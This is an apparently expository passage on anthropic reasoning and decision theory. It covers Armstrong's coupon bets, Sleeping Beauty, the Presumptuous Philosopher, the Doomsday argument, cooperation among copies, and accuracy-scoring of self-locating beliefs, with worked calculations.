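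A causal reasoner can therefore grant Hofstadter's point about the schoolchildren and agree that her copy will choose as she does, but she still compares her two options with the copy's choice held fixed. The defender of cooperation thinks this comparison includes outcomes that can't happen, in which one copy defects and the other cooperates. Leslie (1991) made this reply to Lewis by imagining a universe whose two halves match exactly, so each person has a double in the other half. To kill a bird in the other half, he only has to throw a stone at the matching bird in this one. He called this "quasi-causing" the death, and thought it worked just as well as real causation for getting things done.

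Like the egoist in Dai's copying gift, the causal reasoner has a reason to change her policy if she knows in advance that she will be copied. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) imagines someone who learns that she will be copied tonight and will play a similar game against her copies tomorrow. Resolving tonight to cooperate would cause every copy to cooperate, so even a causal reasoner who doesn't care about her copies should do it.

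### How alike the players must be

Small differences between copies need not matter. Oesterheld thinks it would still be clearly better to cooperate if one copy had forgotten a childhood memory or received the instructions in a different typeface. Suppose a selfish evidential reasoner believes that the other player will match her choice with probability *m*, whichever choice she makes. Cooperating is worth 3*m* and defecting is worth *m* + 5(1 − *m*), so she should cooperate if *m* is above 5/7, or about 71%. With Lewis's payoffs, evidential and causal reasoners choose differently once *m* is above 50.05%, because the $1 million is so much larger than the $1,000.

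An evidential reasoner needs less similarity to the other player if she cares about that player's gains. If she values them at a fraction *a* of her own, the similarity she needs is 5(1 − *a*)/(7 − 3*a*). This falls to 60% when *a* is a quarter and to about 45% when *a* is a half.

In some games, even slight differences are enough to prevent cooperation. Hofstadter describes one invented by the mathematician Bob Wolf. Twenty people sit in separate cubicles with a button each. Anyone who pushes the button gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Perfect copies should hold back. For people who are merely similar, holding back pays better on average only if the chance that all nineteen others do so is above 1/10. If the others decide independently and are equally likely to hold back, each must be at least about 89% likely to do so.

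Wolf said that he would push the button even if the other players were all logicians. In Hofstadter's account of how the worry could grow, you suspect that one of the others might waver, which makes you waver too. You then realise that the others are probably thinking the same thing, so pushing starts to look sensible. Knowing that the others think like you can therefore make matters worse in this game.

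Information about the other players can also remove the reason to cooperate. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who reads the players' postcards, has become almost perfect at predicting their choices, and tells you that eighteen of the nineteen others will defect. Your choice now gives you hardly any evidence about theirs, so an evidential reasoner will defect too. If the postal worker tells everyone something similar, they all defect and end up poorer than if they had heard nothing. They could have avoided this by resolving to cooperate before they heard the predictions. Oesterheld doubts that people are often similar enough for the argument for cooperating to work, and says that even if he received a letter like Hofstadter's, he would not think of his choice as determining the others' with near certainty.

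### Beliefs that make themselves true

In his principles for pricing the coupon, Armstrong assumed that the copies were identical and knew it. To cover agents who differ, he defines a linking as a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach. "We will decide alike" and "we will decide differently" are both linkings. A linking is self-confirming if believing it would lead the agents to decisions that make it true.

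In the prisoner's dilemma, two selfish players who both believe they will choose alike will both cooperate, which makes the belief true. If they both believe they will choose differently, each expects to get 5 by defecting and nothing by cooperating, so both defect and the belief is false. Armstrong also treats causal decision theory as a linking, roughly the belief that the other player will decide as if the two choices were independent. This belief is self-confirming too, but it leads both players to defect.

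An agent who follows Armstrong's anthropic decision theory (ADT) adopts a self-confirming linking with any other agent who would do the same. She then picks the action with the highest expected utility, given the linking and the ordinary probabilities of the worlds. She doesn't need SIA or SSA to make this choice.

Armstrong motivates this with a mystical brand that compels its bearers to cooperate with one another. A causal reasoner would not want the brand for herself, but a common ancestor of two agents would want both to take it. No such brand exists, but Armstrong thinks people who can commit themselves to a course of action can achieve the same result. He claims only that following ADT brings certain gains, not that it is the ideal theory.

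In his version of the coupon bet, the copies serve a common cause, but each has an independent 50% chance of valuing a coupon at 5p more than its face value, perhaps because she likes the colour. Neither cares whether the other likes it. Suppose they believed that they would decide alike at every price. A copy who didn't like the colour would value buying at 1 − 3*x*/2, as before, and would pay up to £2/3 (about 67p). A copy who liked it would add 5p to that value and pay up to 70p. At 68p, only the copy who liked the colour would buy, so the belief would be false whenever the copies' tastes differed.

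Armstrong therefore assumes only that the copies will decide alike at prices below £2/3, where both buy, and above £2/3 plus 5p, where both refuse. Between these prices, neither can assume that the other will decide as she does, so each considers only her own purchase. At even odds, it is worth 50p to one copy and 55p to one who likes the colour, so neither buys. At 68p, for example, both refuse, but only because neither assumes that they will decide alike.

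Armstrong would like to extend cooperation to this range, but asks whether the agents should decide before or after they learn their tastes. The timing matters for the rule "buy if you like the colour" at 68p. A copy who doesn't yet know her taste expects to gain 1.5p if both copies follow the rule. Once she knows, if she still gives heads and tails even odds, the rule is worth 8p to her if she dislikes the colour, because the other copy may buy for the cause. If she likes the colour, the rule costs her 5p, because she pays for her own coupon whichever way the coin fell, and on tails the other copy has only an even chance of buying.

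### When the aims differ more

Two people can both follow ADT without their decisions being linked, because the decisions also depend on what each person wants. Suppose one is a total utilitarian, the other is psychologically selfish, and the coupon costs 60p. Even if both believed they would decide alike, the total utilitarian would buy and the selfish person would refuse. The belief would be false, so neither adopts it. Armstrong uses this to answer the worry that an altruist might wrongly take credit for a selfish person's purchases.

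In the prisoner's dilemma, the same two people could adopt a linking, but they would disagree about whether to do so. If both believe that they will choose alike, the selfish player prefers 3 to 1 and the total utilitarian prefers a total of 6 to a total of 2, so both cooperate, which confirms the belief. But the total utilitarian would cooperate even without the linking, so if they treat their choices as independent, the selfish player can get 5 by defecting. The belief in independence is also self-confirming. The selfish player therefore prefers independence while the total utilitarian prefers the linking, and the definition of ADT includes no rule for deciding between them.

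Agents who differ may agree that they should cooperate and still disagree about how to share the gains. Identical agents avoid this problem because neither can expect to gain at the other's expense when both follow the same strategy. Armstrong says that ADT is incomplete without an agreed method for dividing the gains, but sets the problem aside because it doesn't arise in the coupon bet.

Oesterheld illustrates the problem with three players who reason alike but have different tastes in cake. They can send each other cake but can't communicate.

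| Player | Starts with | Values strawberry at | Values vanilla at | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 vanilla | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 strawberry | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Oesterheld suggests one division that benefits everyone. Player 1 gets one strawberry cake and two vanilla, player 2 gets one strawberry and player 3 gets two vanilla, worth 5, 4 and 2 to them respectively. Everyone also gains if player 2 gets both strawberry cakes and the others get two vanilla each, for values of 4, 8 and 2. Player 1 prefers the first division and player 2 the second, and they can't work out which to choose just from knowing that they reason alike.

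Oesterheld argues that all the players should maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that favour nobody. He does not find a satisfactory way to set the weights. Equal weights are not enough on their own, because a person's preferences don't fix the scale of her utilities. Player 2 would make the same choices if her utilities were 400 for strawberry and 100 for vanilla, but her wishes would then dominate the sum.

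Putting everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 removes that problem, but it can leave some people worse off than if they had not cooperated. If a millionaire and a beggar each gave the other's wishes the same weight as their own, the millionaire would spend half her fortune on the beggar's wishes and get little in return. Oesterheld prefers weights that give everyone the same expected gain from the compromise. This still requires comparing one person's gains with another's, and it is unclear what the gains should be measured against.

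Such weights may not exist. In the cake example, maximizing a weighted sum gives all the strawberry cake to the player with the highest weighted value for strawberry, and likewise for vanilla. Unless there is a tie, at least one of the three players gets no cake, which is worse for her than keeping what she had.

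## The Presumptuous Philosopher, the Doomsday argument and what bets show about belief

SIA and SSA each have a notorious consequence. Someone who accepts SIA seems able to settle questions of physics without doing experiments, and someone who accepts SSA seems able to infer, just from how early she lives in human history, that humanity will probably end sooner than she had thought. Armstrong claims that both problems go away once we specify what the person wants.

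### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Bostrom raised the problem for SIA in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, another chapter of *Anthropic Bias*. He imagines that in the year 2100, physicists have two candidate theories left. The universe contains a trillion trillion observers on the first theory and a trillion trillion trillion on the second. Nothing else favours either theory, and the physicists are about to run an experiment that will refute one of them. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already makes the second theory about a trillion times more likely.

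Bostrom doubts the philosopher's reasoning. He sees no relevant difference between this case and the incubator, so he rejects SIA in both. SIA can make someone confident that the population is larger despite strong evidence against it. Suppose a wheel spin determines how many people are created, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million and otherwise one. Someone who finds herself in a room and follows SIA will be about 99.9% sure that a million people were created.

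Bostrom also describes a case in which this reasoning would be right. A messenger picks a possible person at random, checks whether that person exists, and reports back. A report that the person exists is evidence for a populous universe. But the messenger could also have reported that the person didn't exist, whereas nobody can learn that she herself doesn't exist.

The philosopher's claim can be turned into a coupon bet. Suppose the theories are equally likely, the smaller universe contains one such philosopher, and the larger contains *N*. Each can buy, at price *x*, a coupon that pays £1 if the larger-universe theory is true. (Armstrong notes that SIA would favour neither theory if each universe contained exactly one presumptuous philosopher. What matters is the number of people in the philosopher's position, not the total number of observers.) This is the original bet with *N* copies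 on tails, so a total utilitarian's break-even price is £*N*/(*N* + 1), which for a trillion philosophers is about a trillionth of a pound below £1. A psychologically selfish philosopher would pay only £1/2, whatever *N* is.

Armstrong suggests that people usually imagine the philosopher as selfish, and so find the extreme odds absurd. They usually imagine Beauty as serving a cause or caring about all her copies, which may be why two-to-one odds seem more reasonable for her. Armstrong thinks that for an altruistic philosopher, betting at the extreme odds is no stranger than any other choice based on multiplying a huge benefit by a tiny probability.

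Suppose the physicists run their experiment, which gives the wrong answer one time in a million, and it favours the smaller universe. The psychologically selfish philosopher will now pay only a millionth of a pound. If *N* is a trillion, the total utilitarian will still pay more than 99p. At 99p, the purchase will almost certainly waste the money, but there is a one in a million chance that a trillion philosophers will each make a penny. That would be £10 billion in all, so the chance has an expected value of about £10,000. Someone who dislikes this bet can object to adding up pennies across a trillion people, or to gambling on such small chances, without taking a position on SIA.

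Bostrom's last objection is that if one theory implies an infinite universe with infinitely many observers, a follower of SIA must be certain that it is true. Armstrong claims an advantage here, because his theory still works with infinitely many observers if the agents' utilities are bounded. That condition holds for the psychologically selfish philosopher, who can win at most £1, but not for a total utilitarian whose utility is the sum of everyone's winnings, since that sum has no bound.

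### The selfish philosopher's two prices

Armstrong treats selfishness as a single objective when he discusses the philosopher, although he separates two kinds earlier in the paper. The physically selfish kind brings the paradox back. Suppose the smaller universe's only philosopher is equally likely to be any of the *N* who would exist in the larger one. A given philosopher then ignores almost all the ways the smaller universe could turn out, as the physically selfish Beauty does when there are many possible copies. Her break-even price is therefore *N*/(*N* + 1), the same as the total utilitarian's. Armstrong defended the altruist's odds by pointing to the other philosophers' winnings, but a physically selfish philosopher doesn't value those winnings.

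Beluga accepted a version of this point in *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*. After arguing that selfish people should pay £2/3 for the original coupon, Beluga conceded that the Presumptuous Philosopher could be used against this conclusion, which seems to commit selfish people to extreme odds on a very large universe without empirical evidence for one. Beluga did not think the objection was very strong, but put off explaining why.

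One defence is that, judged in advance, her odds reflect indifference to other people rather than confidence in the second theory. If the universe is small, the person who wastes money on the coupon is almost certainly somebody else, whom she doesn't care about. But by the time she speaks to the physicists, she knows that she exists. On her assumptions, her existence was *N* times as likely under the second theory, so she should now believe that theory as firmly as the original philosopher did.

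Her odds depend on how likely she was to exist under each theory. If the smaller universe would have contained her with probability *s*, and the larger with probability *t*, her price is *t*/(*s* + *t*). Setting *s* at 1/*N* and *t* at 1 gives the extreme price. But the two theories might describe Earth identically and differ only over how many distant planets have philosophers like her. She would then exist in either case, so *s* would equal *t* and she would pay £1/2. Bostrom's story doesn't specify which assumption is right, and she couldn't find out from the physicists' experiment.

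### The Doomsday argument

The Doomsday argument, the problem for SSA, is older. The physicist Brandon Carter thought of it first but did not publish it, and the philosopher John Leslie first set it out clearly in print in 1989. *The Doomsday Argument*, also from *Anthropic Bias*, gives a worked example of Leslie's version. Suppose the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion. About 60 billion have lived so far, so a person alive today has a birth rank of roughly 60 billion. If she treats herself as a random pick from all humans, any particular rank has a probability of 1 in 200 billion on the first hypothesis and 1 in 200 trillion on the second. Her rank is therefore a thousand times as likely if humanity ends early. If she had given the smaller total a probability of 5%, its odds rise from 5:95 to 5,000:95, a probability of about 98%.

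Bostrom compares this to drawing a numbered ball from an urn that contains either ten balls or a million. If the ball is number 7, the urn almost certainly contains ten. He stresses that the argument only shifts a person's starting probabilities, so someone who was very confident of a long future may remain fairly confident. Richard Gott, who found the argument independently, used a simpler method to estimate with 95% confidence that between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion more people would be born. Bostrom objects that this method leaves out everything else we know about the risks.

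The Sleeping Beauty problem has the same structure as the Doomsday argument, with possible populations of one or two wakings. Learning that it is Monday is like learning that you have an early birth rank, so under the self-sampling assumption (SSA) it makes a second waking less likely.

The shift disappears under SIA. A history with 200 trillion people has a thousand times as many people one might have been, so SIA multiplies its odds by a thousand. Learning that one's birth rank is early then divides them by a thousand. Bostrom says that this exact cancellation may be the best thing about SIA. But it works only for people who know their rank among all observers. If there are intelligent aliens, nobody on Earth knows their own rank, and a follower of SIA still has the Presumptuous Philosopher's bias towards populous universes.

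### Coupons on survival

*Doomsday argument for Anthropic Decision Theory*, a forum post in which Armstrong first worked on the problem, explains why asking how much an agent would pay to prevent extinction doesn't isolate the Doomsday argument's effect on decisions. An averager's answer would depend mainly on whether she expected future people to be happier than average.

In his 2017 paper, Armstrong uses coupons that don't affect the future. Event X ensures humanity's survival, and event Y is equally likely but unrelated to survival. An agent must choose between a coupon that pays £1 if X happens and one that pays £1 if Y happens. Suppose that each event has a probability of 1/2, and that 1,000 people will ever live if humanity survives and 100 if it doesn't.

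A pound raises the average by 1/1,000 in the larger population and by 1/100 in the smaller one. The coupon on X pays out only if humanity survives, so an averager values it at

1/2 × 1/1,000 = 0.0005.

The coupon on Y may pay out in either case, so she values it at

1/2 × (1/2 × 1/1,000 + 1/2 × 1/100) = 0.00275.

She prefers Y by a factor of 5.5. A total utilitarian is indifferent, because each coupon has a 1/2 chance of adding £1 to the total.

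Someone who mistook the averager for a total utilitarian would conclude that she expected humanity to die out. To her, a certain £1 is worth 1/2 × 1/1,000 + 1/2 × 1/100 = 0.0055, so she treats the coupon on X as a 1 in 11 chance of £1. This is also the probability of survival that SSA gives to a person who knows that she is one of the first 100:

(1/2 × 1/1,000) ÷ (1/2 × 1/1,000 + 1/2 × 1/100) = 1/11.

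Yet the averager thinks humanity has an even chance. Armstrong calls her behaviour a quirk of her preferences, and not a fear of doom.

As in the bet with bystanders, the quirk shrinks if the average includes many other people. If it includes 9,900 aliens who exist whether or not humanity survives, Y is worth only 4.5% more than X.

The result also depends on there being only one coupon. If everyone who ever lives receives a copy of the chosen coupon, a payout raises the average by £1 whatever the population, so the averager is indifferent. A total utilitarian values X at 1/2 × 1,000 = £500 and Y at 1/2 × (1/2 × 1,000 + 1/2 × 100) = £275, so he looks unusually optimistic about survival, although neither he nor the averager has changed their mind about the probability.

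Armstrong also links SSA-like behaviour to psychologically selfish agents, but he analyses the coupons only for the averager. A psychologically selfish person who knows that the coupon is hers has a 1/2 chance of £1 whichever event it pays out on, so she has no reason to prefer Y. She would prefer Y only if she had to choose before learning who would receive the coupon, since her chance of being that person is 1 in 1,000 if humanity survives and 1 in 100 if it doesn't. People who worry about the Doomsday argument already know roughly when they live, so those who are selfish should not behave like the averager.

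*Doomsday argument for Anthropic Decision Theory* illustrates the averager's quirk with a decision about saving. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of reaching the next generation, the number of people who have ever lived grows by 10% each generation, and a resource grows by 20% if this generation leaves it for the next. A total utilitarian expects 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 units from waiting and one unit from using the resource now, so he waits. An averager divides the later benefit by a population 1.1 times as large, which gives about 0.98 units, so he uses the resource now.

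Total utilitarians can also seem to fear doom. The same post discusses Katja Grace's argument that followers of SIA should expect whatever stops life from filling the universe to lie ahead of us, since many civilisations would then have reached our stage. Suppose this obstacle is equally likely to lie in the past, leaving us as the only civilisation, or in the future, with 99 civilisations at our stage. Each civilisation can pay for protection against a future obstacle. One that cares only about itself will pay up to half of what protection would be worth if it knew the danger was ahead. Total utilitarian civilisations whose decisions are linked will each pay up to 99/100 of that amount, because one civilisation wastes the fee if the obstacle is in the past, while 99 benefit if it is in the future. The fraction is again *N*/(*N* + 1), even though the probability that the danger lies ahead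 is still 1/2.

### What a bet leaves open

Armstrong concludes that there is no reason to fear extinction more than the objective probabilities imply. The coupons don't quite establish this. They show how someone could bet as if she accepted the Doomsday argument without believing it. But John Leslie thought that our birth rank was evidence of a shorter future, and whether he was right doesn't depend on how anyone bets or values a pound in a large population.

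The coupons do make the belief costly to act on. A total utilitarian who accepts SSA's figure of 1/11 values the coupon on X at about 9p and the coupon on Y at 50p, so she would pay up to 41p to swap the X coupon for the Y coupon. The swap is worth nothing by the probabilities that held before anyone had a birth rank, so she has a reason to commit in advance not to make it. But if she hasn't committed, she can say that she now has evidence that the earlier probabilities left out.

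Armstrong argues that probability is the wrong tool for such cases. Long-run accuracy can't settle them, since one can count either awakenings or experiments. "I expect to see heads" might mean that this person will see heads or that someone exactly like her will. People's intuitions about what they will experience evolved where nobody was duplicated, so he sees no reason to trust them here. Some theorems show that reasonable degrees of belief must obey the rules of probability, but they allow different starting points, so they don't determine whether to use SSA or SIA. Dutch book arguments can't settle that choice until we know how much the copies care about each other. In Armstrong's view, betting odds no longer match beliefs in these cases, and the best arguments for having such beliefs no longer apply either.

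In a comment under *The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory*, he acknowledged that, to philosophers who study anthropic probability, he answers the wrong question in his paper and calls theirs meaningless, without arguing from first principles that such probabilities don't exist or don't matter. A commenter in the forum discussion *Papers framing anthropic questions as decision problems* objected that his theory adds up utility instead of using probabilities, and so violates the axioms that define a utility maximiser. That seems too strong, since his agents do maximise expected utility using the ordinary probabilities of the worlds, though they have no probability for being one copy rather than another.

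Keeping those ordinary probabilities weakens the claim that there is nothing to believe. When Armstrong says that the risk of extinction is just the objective risk, he is telling people not to change their estimate because of their birth rank. That is a view about evidence, and followers of SSA disagree with it. If the question were meaningless, it would be as wrong to say that the Doomsday argument leaves the risk unchanged as to say that the argument raises the risk.

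Someone can also accept everything Armstrong says about decisions and still want to know what people can learn from the fact that they exist and from where they find themselves, which is the question anthropic reasoning starts with. An updateless altruist may not need the answer to make her choices, but a selfish person who follows causal decision theory might, and a curious person can ask whether the universe is infinite without planning to bet on it. Telling them that the answer makes no difference given certain values and a certain decision theory doesn't help if they accept neither. But an altruist who says she believes SIA and overrides it whenever she has to choose should be able to explain what she means by believing it.

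*Anthropical Motte and Bailey in two versions of Sleeping Beauty*, a forum post that argues against thirders, separates betting from belief. It claims that its own view and the thirder's can be translated into each other, and that both sides will accept the same bets but still disagree about whether waking up is evidence that this particular coin fell tails. It accuses thirders of defending the bets, which nobody disputes, and then claiming to have defended the belief.

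If the belief is real, the Presumptuous Philosopher may be less damaging to SIA than Bostrom thought. A thirder who gives tails 2/3 when it leads to two wakings has no obvious reason to change her rule when it leads to a thousand or a trillion. She could accept the philosopher's confidence as an unwelcome consequence of a simple rule, much as some total utilitarians accept that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a small and very happy one. Under Armstrong's approach, a psychologically selfish thirder need not bet like the philosopher, but she would still have to agree with him.

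### Scoring beliefs for accuracy

Another way to find the right belief is to ask which one would be most accurate. Kierland and Monton (2003), in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, score a belief by the square of its distance from the truth, so that lower scores are better. Someone who gives heads a probability of *h* scores (1 − *h*)² if the coin fell heads and *h*² if it fell tails. (They don't use the plain distance because it would reward people for rounding nearly every probability to 0 or 1.)

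On tails, Beauty holds her belief at two wakings. If she adds up the inaccuracy of both, the expected total is

1/2 × (1 − *h*)² + 1/2 × 2*h*²,

which is lowest when *h* is 1/3. If she averages over the wakings, the expected figure is

1/2 × (1 − *h*)² + 1/2 × *h*²,

which is lowest when *h* is 1/2.

| Probability of heads | Expected total inaccuracy | Expected average inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 ≈ 0.333 | 5/18 ≈ 0.278 |
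| 1/2 | 3/8 = 0.375 | 1/4 = 0.250 |

These are the total utilitarian's and the averager's calculations from the coupon bet, with penalties in place of pounds. Adding the penalties makes 2/3 the best probability for tails, and averaging them makes it 1/2, the same as the two break-even prices. The choice between adding and averaging was an ethical question in the coupon bet and is now a question about belief, which may or may not be easier to settle.

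Kierland and Monton think Sleeping Beauty may either want all her opinions, taken together, to be as accurate as possible, or care only about the opinion she holds now. In the second case she averages because she doesn't know which opinion that is. On this view, two people with the same evidence can reasonably disagree about a fair coin because they have different goals. Armstrong says something similar about their bets.

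For a person who may have been duplicated, however, Kierland and Monton argue that average inaccuracy is the only appropriate measure, because she should try to get her own beliefs right and not make them less accurate for the sake of other people's. They contrast this with a case in which everyone will suffer pain in proportion to the inaccuracy of their belief. A utilitarian would then have an ethical reason on Sunday to want everyone to assign heads a probability of 1/3 on Monday, but Kierland and Monton think the correct belief would still be 1/2.

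This reply makes the believer selfish about accuracy, and "her own beliefs" is as ambiguous as "her own money" was. Take the incubator with Beauty and Snow White, where heads produces one of them at random. If Beauty counts the inaccuracy of whoever exists on heads, her best probability for heads is 1/2. If she counts only Beauty's inaccuracy, and ignores the world that contains Snow White alone, her expected inaccuracy is

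1/4 × (1 − *h*)² + 1/2 × *h*²,

which is lowest at 1/3. Both versions of Beauty care about no one's accuracy but their own.

An averager also has to decide which opinions to average. Once Beauty knows it is Monday, Kierland and Monton count one opinion in each world, so both methods give heads 1/2. If the tails average still included Tuesday's Beauty, Monday's inaccuracy would count for only half as much there, because Tuesday's Beauty will know that the coin fell tails and have no inaccuracy. The best probability for heads would then be 2/3, which is SSA's figure and the small-scale version of the Doomsday shift. Kierland and Monton avoid that shift by leaving Tuesday's Beauty out, but Beauty then no longer revises her beliefs by the usual rule when she learns the day. They accept this because they think the rule sometimes fails when information is lost.

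Repeating the experiment adds a further choice. *Sleeping Beauty*, a forum post on the accuracy approach, considers a run of two experiments in which the first coin falls heads and the second tails, giving three wakings, and describes several ways to combine their scores. Suppose we average over all the wakings in a run of two. Heads-heads has two wakings, each mixed result has three, and tails-tails has four. The expected inaccuracy is then

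5/12 × (1 − *h*)² + 7/12 × *h*²,

and the best probability for heads is 5/12. With longer runs it approaches 1/3, just as extra bystanders moved the averager's price towards the total utilitarian's. It would be odd if Beauty's confidence in today's coin depended on how many more experiments the researchers had planned.

Not everyone accepts that averaging favours halfers even in a single experiment. *Sleeping beauty and the current chance evidential immodest dominance axiom*, a later reply in *Synthese*, argues that a rival belief dominates the halfer's in average accuracy, while no belief dominates the thirder's.

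Besides their argument from scoring, Kierland and Monton consider the hypothesis that the world splits into a billion duplicate worlds every second. Most people would give this a very low probability, but not zero. Someone who applies the thirder's reasoning to duplicates would have to multiply its odds by a billion each second, and would soon be almost certain of it. Frank Arntzenius, who accepts the thirder's answer for duplicates, avoids this by giving the hypothesis a probability of exactly zero. Kierland and Monton think that is unreasonable, because he could then never come to believe it, even if God appeared and told everyone it was true. Their objection is another form of the Presumptuous Philosopher problem, and it depends on a judgement about what the evidence supports, not on a bet or a score.
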